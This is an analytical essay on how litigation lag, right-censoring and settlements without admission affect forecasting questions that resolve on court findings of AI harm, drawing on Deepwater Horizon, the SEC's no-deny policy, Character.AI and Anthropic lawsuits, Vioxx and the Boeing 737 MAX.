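A forecasting question with a deadline can close while a lawsuit is still pending, so any later judgment goes uncounted. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ends before an event that may still happen. A medical study has the same problem if it ends while some of its patients are still alive, because it can't record how long they will live.

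A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a question is open for T years, harms are equally likely at any time in that period, and a court eventually confirms every one of them. Suppose also that the lag from harm to judgment is exponentially distributed with a mean of m years, so a harm still awaiting judgment has the same chance of receiving one next month however long ago it happened.

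A harm at time t leaves T − t years until the deadline, so the chance that a court confirms it in time is 1 − e^(−(T − t)/m). Averaging this over all values of t from 0 to T gives

share confirmed = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

If the question is open for five years and the mean lag is also five years, the formula reduces to e^(−1), or about 37%. Almost two thirds of the harms would happen before the deadline without a court confirming them in time. Other lags and a longer window give these results:

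| Mean lag | Question open for 5 years | Question open for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63% | 80% |
| 5 years | 37% | 57% |
| 8 years | 26% | 43% |

Even with a mean lag of only two years, a ten-year question misses a fifth of the harms. The percentages of harms captured are too high in practice, because they assume every harm eventually gets a finding. If only a third did, the 37% would fall to about 12%.

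The exponential model makes very short lags too common, because a real lag is the sum of several steps that each take time. With a mean of five years, the model predicts that courts confirm 18% of harms within a year, but the median federal case takes almost three years just to reach trial. If every case took at least two years and the remaining time averaged three, the mean would still be five years, but courts would confirm only 22% of the harms before a five-year question closed.

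Harms from AI are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the period, since more people use AI each year and AI is becoming more capable. If the number of harms doubled every year, most would happen shortly before the deadline, and the share confirmed in a five-year window would fall from 37% to 21%, even with the exponential lag.

Right-censoring also makes it hard to learn the true lag from early cases. In the model with a mean lag of five years, the harms that courts confirm within a five-year window have an average lag of only 1.4 years. A forecaster who concludes from the first few finished AI cases that courts are fast could be underestimating the lag for this reason.

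### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion is a good case for measuring the time from harm to judgment because the harm has a clear date and the court record is unusually complete. On April 20, 2010, a well that the rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, names the 11 men who died and records at least 17 injuries and 87 days of leaking oil.

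| Date | Event | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2010 | Relatives of two missing workers file the first lawsuits | 2 days |
| April 23, 2010 | The Coast Guard suspends the search for the 11 men | 3 days |
| December 15, 2010 | The US government sues BP and others | 8 months |
| February 22, 2012 | The judge rules that BP owes penalties and cleanup costs | 1 year 10 months |
| January 2013 | BP pleads guilty to manslaughter | 2 years 9 months |
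| February 25, 2013 | The trial on the causes begins | 2 years 10 months |
| September 4, 2014 | The judge finds gross negligence | 4 years 4 months |
| January 15, 2015 | The judge decides how much oil escaped | 4 years 9 months |
| April 4, 2016 | The judge approves a settlement | 5 years 11 months |

The deaths were known almost immediately. *Search for workers ends* (Mcgilland and Schwartz) reports that when the Coast Guard called off the search after three days, officials said they believed the men had never made it off the platform. WBUR (2010) reported the first negligence suits the same day, so almost all of the delay came after filing.

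Nor was it mainly a delay in getting to trial. The government's case reached trial in 26 months, faster than today's federal median, even though the trial started a year late because BP and the private plaintiffs had agreed on two class settlements. The judge, Carl Barbier, then took more than 16 months after the trial ended to issue his findings. He tried the case without a jury and had to decide, for example, whether unstable cement had caused the blowout. (He found that it had not.)

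No appeals court ruled on the finding of gross negligence. In November 2014, Barbier refused BP's request for a new trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015), and BP appealed, but the case settled before the appeal was decided. The *Consent Decree Among Defendant BP Exploration & Production Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016) ended the case without further findings or admissions. A question that required the finding to survive an appeal would therefore still not have resolved Yes.

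In June 2014 an appeals court upheld the narrower ruling of February 2012, and in 2015 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But that ruling established only that BP was liable for the spill, without deciding how careless the company had been.

Even the size of the settlement depends on what one counts. EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* gives $14.9 billion, including a $5.5 billion water-pollution penalty. ECO Magazine's *Judge Finalizes $20.8 Billion Penalty for Deepwater Horizon Oil Disaster* also counts other claims by the Gulf states and local governments. Courthouse News' *Judge OKs $20 Billion BP Oil Spill Settlement* puts the states' part of those claims at almost $5 billion. People would therefore have disagreed over the answer to a question about whether BP would pay at least $15 billion.

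Suppose a five-year question had opened in April 2009 on whether a court would find that gross negligence had caused a deadly oil-rig disaster. The explosion came a year later, but the question would still have resolved No because Barbier's findings came more than four months after the deadline. With a lag this long, only disasters in the first seven and a half months of a five-year window, or 12.5% of it, get a finding in time. An exponential lag with the same mean would give 40%, so the simple formula can be far too optimistic.

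### Harms listed under the date of the verdict

A long lag also makes it unclear when a harm happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. Its entry on the K.G.M. verdict, *US Jury Finds Meta and YouTube Liable for AI-Driven Social Media Harm*, is dated March 26, 2026, the day after the jury decided. The entry classifies the case as an AI incident because the apps use AI to recommend content. But K.G.M. was 20 by then and, according to the entry, had been addicted to social media since childhood.

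Counting the monitor's incidents by year would put her injury in 2026. If many old cases reached verdicts in 2027, the count could rise that year even if AI had become safer. The entry's explanation, which the site labels as AI-generated, also overstates the verdict. According to the explanation, the court found the companies negligent for harm caused by addictive, AI-driven features, but the verdict form doesn't identify any feature.

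The sample question has the same weakness, because the court's finding must fall within the five years but the harm need not. A finding in the first month about a disaster from three years earlier would count, although the headline is about what an AI model *will* do.

If harms had happened at a steady rate for decades, the two timing errors would roughly cancel out, because courts would confirm about as many harms from before the window as they left unconfirmed at its end. Powerful AI models are too new for many old cases to be waiting for a judgment, so for now a court-based count will mostly be too low.

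Some harms don't have a single date. A chatbot might give a patient bad advice for two years before the patient dies, and the family might learn of the conversations a year later. A forecaster who wants to know when a model became dangerous would care more about the date of the first conversation than the date of the death, though the death is the more obvious one to use.

### What speeds cases up and what stalls them

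An admission can make years of argument unnecessary. In January 2013, BP admitted that its two most senior supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the 11 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Most people asking about the deaths would have had their answer then, about 20 months before the civil finding. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came much faster because it was made outside court, but a resolution source limited to judgments would exclude it.

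Some courts are also much quicker than others. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) reports that the median civil case reached trial in 16.4 months in the Southern District of Florida in 2025 and in 17.9 months in the Eastern District of Virginia. In Washington, D.C., the median was 66.4 months in the year to June 2026, four times as long as in southern Florida. Plaintiffs can't freely choose the fastest court, because the case usually needs some connection to the place. Many leading AI developers are in San Francisco, where federal cases that ended during trial took a median of 36.9 months.

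A judge can speed up a case by deciding some issues early, as Barbier did in 2012, or by ordering an expedited trial. Preliminary injunctions can come much sooner than a trial, but they are weak evidence of what happened. They aren't always quick either. Florida appears to have waited almost ten weeks so far for a ruling on its request for one against OpenAI.

Courts can also stay (pause) a case, often until a related case ends. In late 2011, federal regulators cited BP for safety violations at the well. BP appealed, and the appeals were still on hold in April 2016, pending the outcome of the main lawsuit.

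Bankruptcy is another common reason for a stay, and it often leads to further disputes. U.S. Courts reports a national median of 34.2 months for bankruptcy appeals in the year to September 2025, though the median was 13 months in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Lawsuits against Character Technologies, which filed for bankruptcy in October, may therefore take considerably longer than lawsuits ordinarily do.

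Consolidation, which puts similar lawsuits before one judge, can speed up some judgments and delay others. The Deepwater Horizon disaster led to about 3,000 cases with more than 100,000 named claimants, and a single trial on the causes was surely faster than thousands of separate ones. But individual plaintiffs may wait years while lawyers prepare a few cases or negotiate a settlement for everyone. In northern Florida, where the earplug cases were consolidated, only nine of the 148,428 cases that closed in the year to September 2025 ended during a trial. Consolidation may therefore help a forecaster who needs one finding about a common cause, but probably not one who needs 50 separate verdicts.

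### Judgments about models nobody uses any more

If an AI system had caused a disaster on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the case had taken as long as the Deepwater Horizon case, the judge's findings would come out in April 2027. They would describe a model from before the era of AI agents, and most of what forecasters now worry about would have happened in the meantime.

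The May 2025 ruling in Walters v. OpenAI was about a false accusation ChatGPT wrote in 2023, and OpenAI had released several better models by then. The ruling is weak evidence of how often current models invent accusations, and even weaker evidence of whether an AI agent could shut down a power grid.

Slow judgments are less of a problem for scoring forecasts than for making policy. A forecaster who expects an AI catastrophe before 2030 could agree to wait for a court finding. If the finding took as long as it did after Deepwater Horizon, the question would have to stay open until mid-2034 to cover a disaster at the end of 2029, and longer if the finding had to survive an appeal. A government deciding whether to restrict the next generation of models would have almost no use for an answer in 2034.

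A large enough disaster could also slow the courts. The median federal civil case took 28.3 months to reach trial in the year to June 2021 and 35.7 months two years later, probably in large part because the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted jury trials. An AI-run cyberattack that disabled court computers, or an engineered pandemic, could delay trials in the same way, so judgments might take longest for the events that forecasters most want to confirm.

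## Settlements without an admission of fault

A forecaster willing to wait years for a court's finding may still not get one, because the parties can settle at any time. In a settlement without admission, the case ends without the defendant admitting fault or the alleged facts. The defendant may pay a huge sum without the public learning anything more about what happened.

### Why most cases end before a finding

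Trials are rare: only 0.4% of recent federal civil cases ended during one, and California courts tried about 16% of their larger cases.

Some of the other cases ended without a settlement. Some plaintiffs drop their claims, and judges dismiss many claims or decide them on summary judgment. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions about AI, found that two obstacles often ended claims before a court could consider the harm. One is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The other is arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute, often because the user accepted terms of service that require it. Some kinds of harm in classifications of AI incidents rarely reached the courts.

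If a claim survives these obstacles, both sides usually do better financially by settling. Suppose a family sues an AI developer for $10 million, a trial would cost each side $1 million, and both sides think the family has a 50% chance of winning. On average, the family would gain $4 million from a trial and the developer would lose $6 million, so any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. But if the family puts its chance at 80% and the developer puts it at 20%, the family will want at least $7 million and the developer will offer at most $3 million, so they go to trial.

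The same arithmetic affects which harms lead to a court finding. If the evidence is so clear that both sides give the family a 95% chance of winning, they can settle for anything between $8.5 million and $10.5 million. Trials are more likely when the two sides disagree about the evidence, so some of the clearest harms may never produce a verdict.

Uncertainty makes settlement even more attractive. A family that needs money for medical care may prefer $4 million now to a 50% chance of $10 million in three years, and a start-up may not survive a large loss.

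A developer that faces many similar claims has a further reason to avoid a trial. If it loses on an issue, issue preclusion may stop it from contesting that issue in later cases, but a win generally wouldn't bind other plaintiffs. It might pay the first of 70 families more than that family's claim is worth. An appeal would also be risky, because losing it could create a precedent that helps plaintiffs suing other developers.

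Defendants also value secrecy. A confidential settlement hides the amount paid from future plaintiffs and usually keeps documents from discovery out of public view. Plaintiffs sometimes want secrecy too, since few parents would want strangers to read their dead child's conversations with a chatbot.

### What a judge checks before a case settles

The amount of review depends on the kind of settlement:

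| Kind of settlement | What a judge reviews | Whether it establishes any facts |
|---|---|---|
| Private settlement | Usually nothing | No |
| Class settlement | Whether the terms are fair to the people it covers | No, though earlier rulings in the case may |
| Consent judgment | Whether the terms are lawful, clear and reasonable | Only what the defendant admits |
| Assurance to an attorney general | Often nothing, depending on the state | Only what the company admits |
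| Deferred prosecution agreement | Very little | The company usually admits a statement of facts, but no court finds them |

In a ruling on a Citigroup settlement, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2011) wrote that private parties "can settle a case without ever agreeing on the facts". The plaintiff only has to dismiss the complaint. Judges commonly have to approve a settlement on behalf of a child, but they check whether the terms protect the child, not whether the defendant caused the injury.

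A class settlement binds people who took no part in the negotiations, so federal judges must decide whether it is fair, reasonable and adequate. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes the two stages. Preliminary approval lets class members start filing claims. The judge then looks at how many people have claimed or opted out before deciding on final approval. The judge must also weigh the money on offer against the risk of losing at trial, which means considering how strong the case is without deciding it.

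Consent judgments are the type of settlement easiest to mistake for a verdict. The parties write the terms, but a judge signs them as a court order, often with an injunction and a penalty. BP settled over the Deepwater Horizon spill this way.

A company can also give a state attorney general an assurance, a written promise to stop a practice, if the state agrees not to sue or to end its case. In New York, these documents often list "findings" by the Attorney General's office, which the company neither admits nor denies. A question that resolves Yes on "an official finding of harm" could be hard to resolve in such a case, since no judge has made a finding. In 2024, Texas accepted an assurance from Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records, after alleging that the company had exaggerated the product's accuracy. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The outcome didn't establish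 how often the product made mistakes or whether a mistake had hurt a patient.

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions, typically over about three years. A judge has to approve the pause in the case but has little power to reject the deal for being too lenient. Even so, these agreements are often better evidence than other settlements, because the company usually admits to a detailed statement of facts and promises not to contradict it. In a 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A forecaster could rely on that admission as evidence of the deception, but it didn't establish what caused the plane's crashes.

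### The evidence rule on settlements

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties from using a settlement, or statements made while negotiating it, to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. If a developer settles with one family, a second family suing the developer can't use that settlement to prove it was at fault. The second family can sometimes use the settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness who received money is biased. It can also demand the chat logs and internal emails that the first family obtained, because handing over a document in a settled case doesn't protect it from disclosure in later ones.

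Courts have treated consent judgments similarly. Rakoff cited a 1976 appeal ruling that a consent judgment between a federal agency and a company can't be used as evidence in later litigation if no court decided the issues.

Rule 408 encourages people to settle by ensuring that an offer won't be used against them. It also keeps out weak evidence, since a defendant may pay just to be rid of a lawsuit. Only the second purpose matters to forecasters. The committee that drafted the rule acknowledged that the strength of this second argument depends on the size of the offer relative to the claim. A company that pays $50,000 to end a $10 million lawsuit probably wanted to avoid the trouble of fighting it, while one that pays $9 million probably expected to lose.

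### The SEC's "neither admit nor deny" practice

The best-known dispute about settling without admissions concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. Until 1972, a company could accept an SEC penalty and then publicly deny doing anything wrong. The agency worried that these denials made it look as if it was punishing people for things that had never happened. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), it therefore decided to settle only with defendants who agreed not to deny the allegations publicly. It rarely required them to admit the allegations, and they could still dispute the facts in lawsuits that didn't involve the SEC.

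In October 2011, the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund. It alleged that the bank had put mortgage investments it expected to do badly in the fund, told investors that an independent adviser had chosen them, and then bet against those investments. Citigroup made about $160 million, while investors lost more than $700 million. On the day it sued, the SEC asked Judge Rakoff to approve a consent judgment in which Citigroup would pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

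Rakoff refused to approve the settlement, arguing that he couldn't judge whether the payment was fair or the injunction justified without knowing what Citigroup had done. The SEC suggested that the public knew the allegations were true because Citigroup hadn't denied them. Rakoff replied that an allegation that is neither admitted nor denied has no value as evidence, and that businesses often see such settlements as a cost of staying on good terms with a regulator. He compared the deal with one from the previous year, in which Goldman Sachs had at least acknowledged that its marketing materials for a similar investment were incomplete.

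An admission would also have helped the investors who had lost money. ProPublica's *Why a Federal Judge Trashed the SEC's Settlement With Citigroup* points out that without one, they would find it much harder to bring their own lawsuits, which was why Citigroup didn't want to admit fault.

An appeals court overturned Rakoff's decision in June 2014. "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism," it wrote, in a passage quoted in Goodwin's *Second Circuit Chooses Pragmatism* (2014). The court said judges should mainly check whether a consent decree is lawful and clear, resolves the claims, and is free of improper collusion. It also said they can't make the SEC prove its allegations first. Rakoff approved the settlement that August but complained about the appeals court's ruling.

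A Harvard Law Review comment on *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.* gives the main arguments for both sides. One side argues that companies would settle less often if they had to make admissions that private investors could use against them, and that the SEC can't afford to take every case to trial. The other argues that if judges check only procedure, nobody will stop weak deals made by officials who hope to work for the banks later. The comment recommends a compromise in which judges compare the penalty with what the defendant gained and the investors lost, while giving the agency the benefit of the doubt.

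Rakoff and the appeals court disagreed about whether a judge should sign such a settlement, but neither thought that signing it would prove the allegations. That shared view matters more to a forecaster than their dispute. A jury did hear evidence about the fund in 2012, when the SEC's case against a Citigroup employee, Brian Stoker, went to trial. The jury cleared him, but it had to decide only whether he was liable, so its verdict didn't show that Citigroup had treated investors honestly.

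The SEC adjusted its policy after Rakoff's ruling. According to Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026), in 2012 it stopped using the "neither admit nor deny" wording for defendants who had already admitted the same conduct in a criminal case. In 2013, it announced that it would require admissions in certain other cases, such as those where many investors had been harmed.

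Critics continued to object to the ban on denials, which they called a gag rule. Neily (2026), in *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, argues that the ban silenced the people best placed to criticise the SEC. In January 2024 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that without the ban, companies could settle, deny everything and dismiss the penalty as a cost of doing business, after the SEC had given up its chance to prove its case. Appeals courts upheld the policy in 2021 and 2025.

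On May 18, 2026, the SEC dropped its policy of requiring defendants who settle not to deny its allegations, and pledged not to enforce the promises it had already obtained. It said that it knew of no case in which it had tried to reopen a settlement because of a denial, and that most other federal agencies have no such rule. The Supreme Court later declined to hear a challenge to the abandoned policy, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*. The SEC can still settle without an admission or negotiate for one.

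Under the old policy, a company's silence after settling gave a forecaster no evidence about whether the allegations were true, because the settlement required that silence. Now that companies are free to deny the allegations, silence might be evidence that the allegations are true, but only weak evidence, because lawyers often advise clients to say nothing while other lawsuits are pending. A denial is hardly informative either, since companies have good reason to issue one whether or not they did anything wrong.

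The number of SEC settlements is also a poor measure of misconduct. The agency's actions against public companies fell 71% in the 2026 fiscal year (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*), but corporate fraud is unlikely to have fallen nearly as much.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia v. Character Technologies might have given forecasters an early finding on whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) summarises her allegations that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had sexualised conversations with her son and encouraged him to take his own life. She accused the company of negligence and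 also sought to hold it strictly liable, which wouldn't have required her to prove it had been careless.

In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge had to assume that her account was true, so the ruling was not evidence of why Sewell died.

On January 7, 2026, the parties to Garcia's lawsuit told the court that they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as quoted in The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). The agreement included Character's two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four related cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Those cases came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal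 or ask to reopen the case.

The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents didn't reveal the settlement terms. The documents therefore don't show whether the families received a token sum or millions of dollars.

The five settlements are not independent evidence, because the same defendants announced them together, and a company that wants to end a scandal has reason to settle every case at once, including the weak ones. Google's participation is especially hard to interpret. It had rehired Character's founders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, but it had denied any role in designing or managing the company's models. It may have settled because it feared a jury wouldn't believe its denial, or because the cost was trivial for a company of its size.

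The messages quoted in the complaint from Sewell's mother are better evidence than the settlement of whether the chatbot contributed to his death. They are incomplete and were selected by one side, but unlike the settlement, they are about what happened to him.

### Whether a court ordered Anthropic to pay

Settlements can also make it unclear how a forecasting question should resolve, even when everyone knows the terms. In June 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether a US court would "fine, or order a company to pay to claimants" at least $100 million before 2026 because of how the company used data to train a large AI model. At one point, 60 forecasters put the chance at 10%.

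Bartz v. Anthropic was a class action by authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate websites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, and therefore legal without the authors' permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of pirated copies. That part of the case was due to go to trial on December 1, but the parties announced a settlement on August 26. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books.

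Alsup at first declined to approve the deal, then gave it preliminary approval in late September. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She entered judgment and dismissed the case that day, according to the National Law Review.

One could reasonably argue that this should count as Yes. The sum was 15 times the threshold, it was for claimants, and the deal needed a court's approval. The agreement also required Anthropic to put $300 million into the settlement fund within days of preliminary approval, well before the deadline. News reports connected the payment to training. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes it as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Someone who predicted in 2023 that an AI company would soon pay a large sum over its training data would understandably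 want credit.

One argument for No is that no court had ordered Anthropic to pay claimants by the end of 2025, and the final judgment came more than six months after that. Anthropic had agreed to pay, but preliminary approval of the settlement only let the claims process begin.

Second, the payment arguably wasn't about training. Alsup had already decided that issue in Anthropic's favour, leaving the claim that the company had downloaded and kept pirated books. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* tells authors that the deal isn't about AI training. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) adds that it was unclear whether Anthropic had even used the pirated copies for training. A supporter of Yes could answer that the company had collected the books largely to train models, but the question was about how it *used* data.

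It is unclear how Metaculus resolved the question. No is the better reading, because Yes requires an answer to both objections. Forecasters seem to have agreed. On October 30, 2025, about a month after the preliminary approval, the forecast for Yes on a Metaculus copy of the question was 15.5%. It would have been close to 100% if most forecasters had thought the approval counted as an order to pay.

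If the deadline had been one year later, the answer would have been much less certain, because the July 2026 judgment would have come before it. People could reasonably disagree about whether a judgment that puts a settlement into effect is an order to pay. The result might then have depended entirely on what "used data to train" meant.

Other questions about the same lawsuit had clearer rules, but they treated a settlement in opposite ways. The Manifold market *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages* would resolve No if the parties settled without a court order for damages. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) would resolve Yes if the parties announced a settlement, with or without the court's approval. It resolved Yes the day they announced one, though its 11 forecasters had put the chance of an announcement at 25%.

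### How much a large settlement should change a forecaster's mind

A settlement is evidence of harm only if defendants who caused the harm are more likely to agree to it than defendants who didn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot contributed to someone's death, and that companies settle 90% of such cases when the chatbot did contribute and 60% when it didn't. By Bayes' rule, a settlement should raise the forecaster's estimate to only 39%.

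The amount can be more informative. If a company would pay $5 million or more in 20% of the cases in which its chatbot contributed to the harm but in only 5% of the cases in which it didn't, a payment that large should raise the estimated probability that the chatbot contributed from 30% to 63%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones, partly because so many settlements are secret.

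Whether a settlement is large depends on what the defendant stood to lose. Before Anthropic settled, the law professor Edward Lee estimated that it could owe between about $1 billion and $1.05 trillion, according to Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025). The top figure was so high because US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copied, even if the author can't prove any loss. A 1% chance of owing that much would mean an expected loss of $10.5 billion, seven times the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid, so settling would have made sense even if Anthropic had been very likely to win.

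Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion settlement. The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* cites critics who pointed out that the payment was less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time. The best reason to believe that Anthropic acquired pirated books is Alsup's ruling, which came after both sides had presented evidence. The settlement adds very little to that ruling, and its size doesn't measure what the authors lost.

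A large settlement is stronger evidence of harm when the company agrees to it after discovery, because by then it knows what a jury would see. A company that settles within weeks of the complaint may only want to avoid legal fees and bad publicity. Even after discovery, the size of a settlement can depend more on the number of claims than on their strength, as when Merck paid $4.85 billion over the painkiller Vioxx after winning most of its trials.

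A small settlement isn't good evidence that the harm was small. The defendant may have little money. If an AI start-up with $20 million in the bank caused 60 deaths, the families might have to share whatever remained after it had paid its lawyers. The plaintiffs may also have a weak legal claim over a real event. SolarWinds, for example, paid its investors $26 million over a cyberattack that nobody denied had happened.

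A settlement's terms can reveal more than its total, particularly when it pays victims individually. After faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars caused fatal crashes, the company set up a compensation fund in 2014, and people who accepted its money gave up their right to sue. The company had initially linked the defect to 13 deaths, but the fund's administrator reviewed each claim and accepted 124 death claims. If an AI developer set up a similar fund after a disaster, forecasters might get a usable death count from it, even if no court made a finding.

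## What product-liability litigation shows

Courts have ruled on very few injuries from AI, but for decades they have handled product-liability cases over drugs, aircraft and cars that hurt large numbers of people. Many bereaved families are now suing chatbot companies under the same body of law. The older cases give forecasters some idea of whether a court would confirm an AI disaster, and how much of the harm it would confirm.

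### What the plaintiff has to prove

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect is a danger in the design, so every item has it. A failure to warn means the company didn't tell people about a risk, even if the product was well made. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so AI cases will mostly be about design and warnings.

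In most states a company is strictly liable for a defect, so it can lose even if it was careful. Plaintiffs often add a negligence claim, alleging that the company was careless. Under either theory, they must also prove that the defect or carelessness caused the harm.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports an appeal by Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

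A product can pass both tests and still kill people. If everybody knows that chatbots make mistakes, a court might decide that a chatbot's fatal medical advice was no worse than consumers expect. Florida courts also judge a product by the technical knowledge available when the company made it. If no developer in 2027 knew how to keep its models under control, a 2027 model that escaped and killed 500 people might not be legally defective.

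A finding of design defect applies to every copy of the product, which makes it in one way more useful to a forecaster than a finding about a single injury. But it identifies a danger without establishing how many people were hurt.

New EU rules for products put on the market after December 9, 2026 explicitly treat software as a product. They also let courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technically complex for the victim to prove. This helps victims, but a European finding that relies on a presumed causal link is weaker evidence that the product caused the harm than a finding where the victim proved it.

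### Bellwether trials

When thousands of people sue over one product, courts often put their cases before a single judge, who then holds a few test trials. These bellwether trials let both sides see how their arguments do in front of a jury (Fortune, 2026). Each verdict decides only that plaintiff's claim, but it helps the lawyers estimate what the remaining cases are worth and settle them.

Everyone in a bellwether pool chose to sue, and the lawyers influence which cases reach a jury, so bellwethers are not a random sample of victims. A defendant can pay the strongest plaintiffs to settle before trial, and plaintiffs' lawyers can drop the weakest cases. The law professor Eric Goldman says in the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) that both sides are trying to "curate" the social media addiction trials in this way.

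### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. It withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2005, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham had told the Senate a few months earlier that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died.

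The first jury to decide a Vioxx case considered only one death, that of Robert Ernst. His widow, Carol, sued in Texas in 2002, and in August 2005 the jury awarded her about $253 million. State limits on punitive damages would have cut this to about $26 million. In May 2008 an appeals court overturned the award because she hadn't proved that a blood clot triggered by Vioxx had killed him.

Other juries disagreed with each other, in one case about the same heart attack. A New Jersey jury rejected Frederick Humeston's claim in November 2005. The judge ordered a new trial after more evidence emerged about one of Merck's studies, and in 2007 a second jury awarded $47.5 million. In the consolidated federal cases, Judge Eldon Fallon held six bellwether trials. Merck won four, a plaintiff won one, and one jury couldn't agree. Even if the judge had picked those cases at random, one plaintiff's win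 in five verdicts would be compatible with a true success rate for plaintiffs between about 1% and 72%.

Some simple arithmetic explains why a drug could injure so many people while most plaintiffs lost. If a drug multiplies the risk of a heart attack by R, the share of users' heart attacks that it causes is roughly

(R − 1) / R

In Graham's study, the relative risk R of a heart attack was about 1.47 for people on an ordinary dose of Vioxx, compared with people taking a rival painkiller. That means Vioxx caused about 32% of the heart attacks in the ordinary-dose group, so it was probably not the cause for any one patient. On a high dose, R was about 3.58 and the share was 72%. A plaintiff needs a share above 50%, which means the drug must have more than doubled the risk. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court overturned another Vioxx verdict because the family lacked adequate studies showing that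 the risk had doubled for patients like their relative.

On November 9, 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its drug Vioxx, without admitting fault. To qualify, people had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or a stroke soon after taking enough Vioxx, but not that the drug was the cause. About 33,000 of some 50,000 claimants received money. That figure isn't a count of the people Vioxx harmed, because it includes many who would have had a heart attack anyway and leaves out everyone who never claimed.

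Merck also agreed in 2011 to plead guilty to a misdemeanour, but the charge was for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before regulators had approved that use. No American court adopted Graham's estimate or any other total.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The death tolls of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were clear without a court finding, because the airlines knew who had boarded. A Lion Air plane crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor.

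Relatives started suing Boeing in November 2018. Three years later, Boeing accepted sole responsibility for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines passengers, who in return gave up their claims for punitive damages. After that, jurors in the civil trials had to decide only how much to award for each family's loss and each passenger's suffering before the impact, not why the plane had crashed. Boeing settled nearly all the cases. The first verdict came in November 2025, more than six and a half years after the crash, when a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a consultant for the United Nations.

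The criminal case was about deceiving regulators, which Boeing had admitted in its 2021 agreement with prosecutors. The agreement attributed the deception to two of the company's pilots, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

Yet the criminal case did produce a finding about all 346 deaths. Prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting the families, who argued that this violated their rights as crime victims. The government replied that the families weren't legally victims of a fraud on a regulator. Judge Reed O'Connor therefore had to decide whether the fraud had led to the crashes. In October 2022 he ruled that it had, and that the 346 people would not have died without it. He reasoned that regulators with honest information would have required more training, and that the pilots could then have coped with the software.

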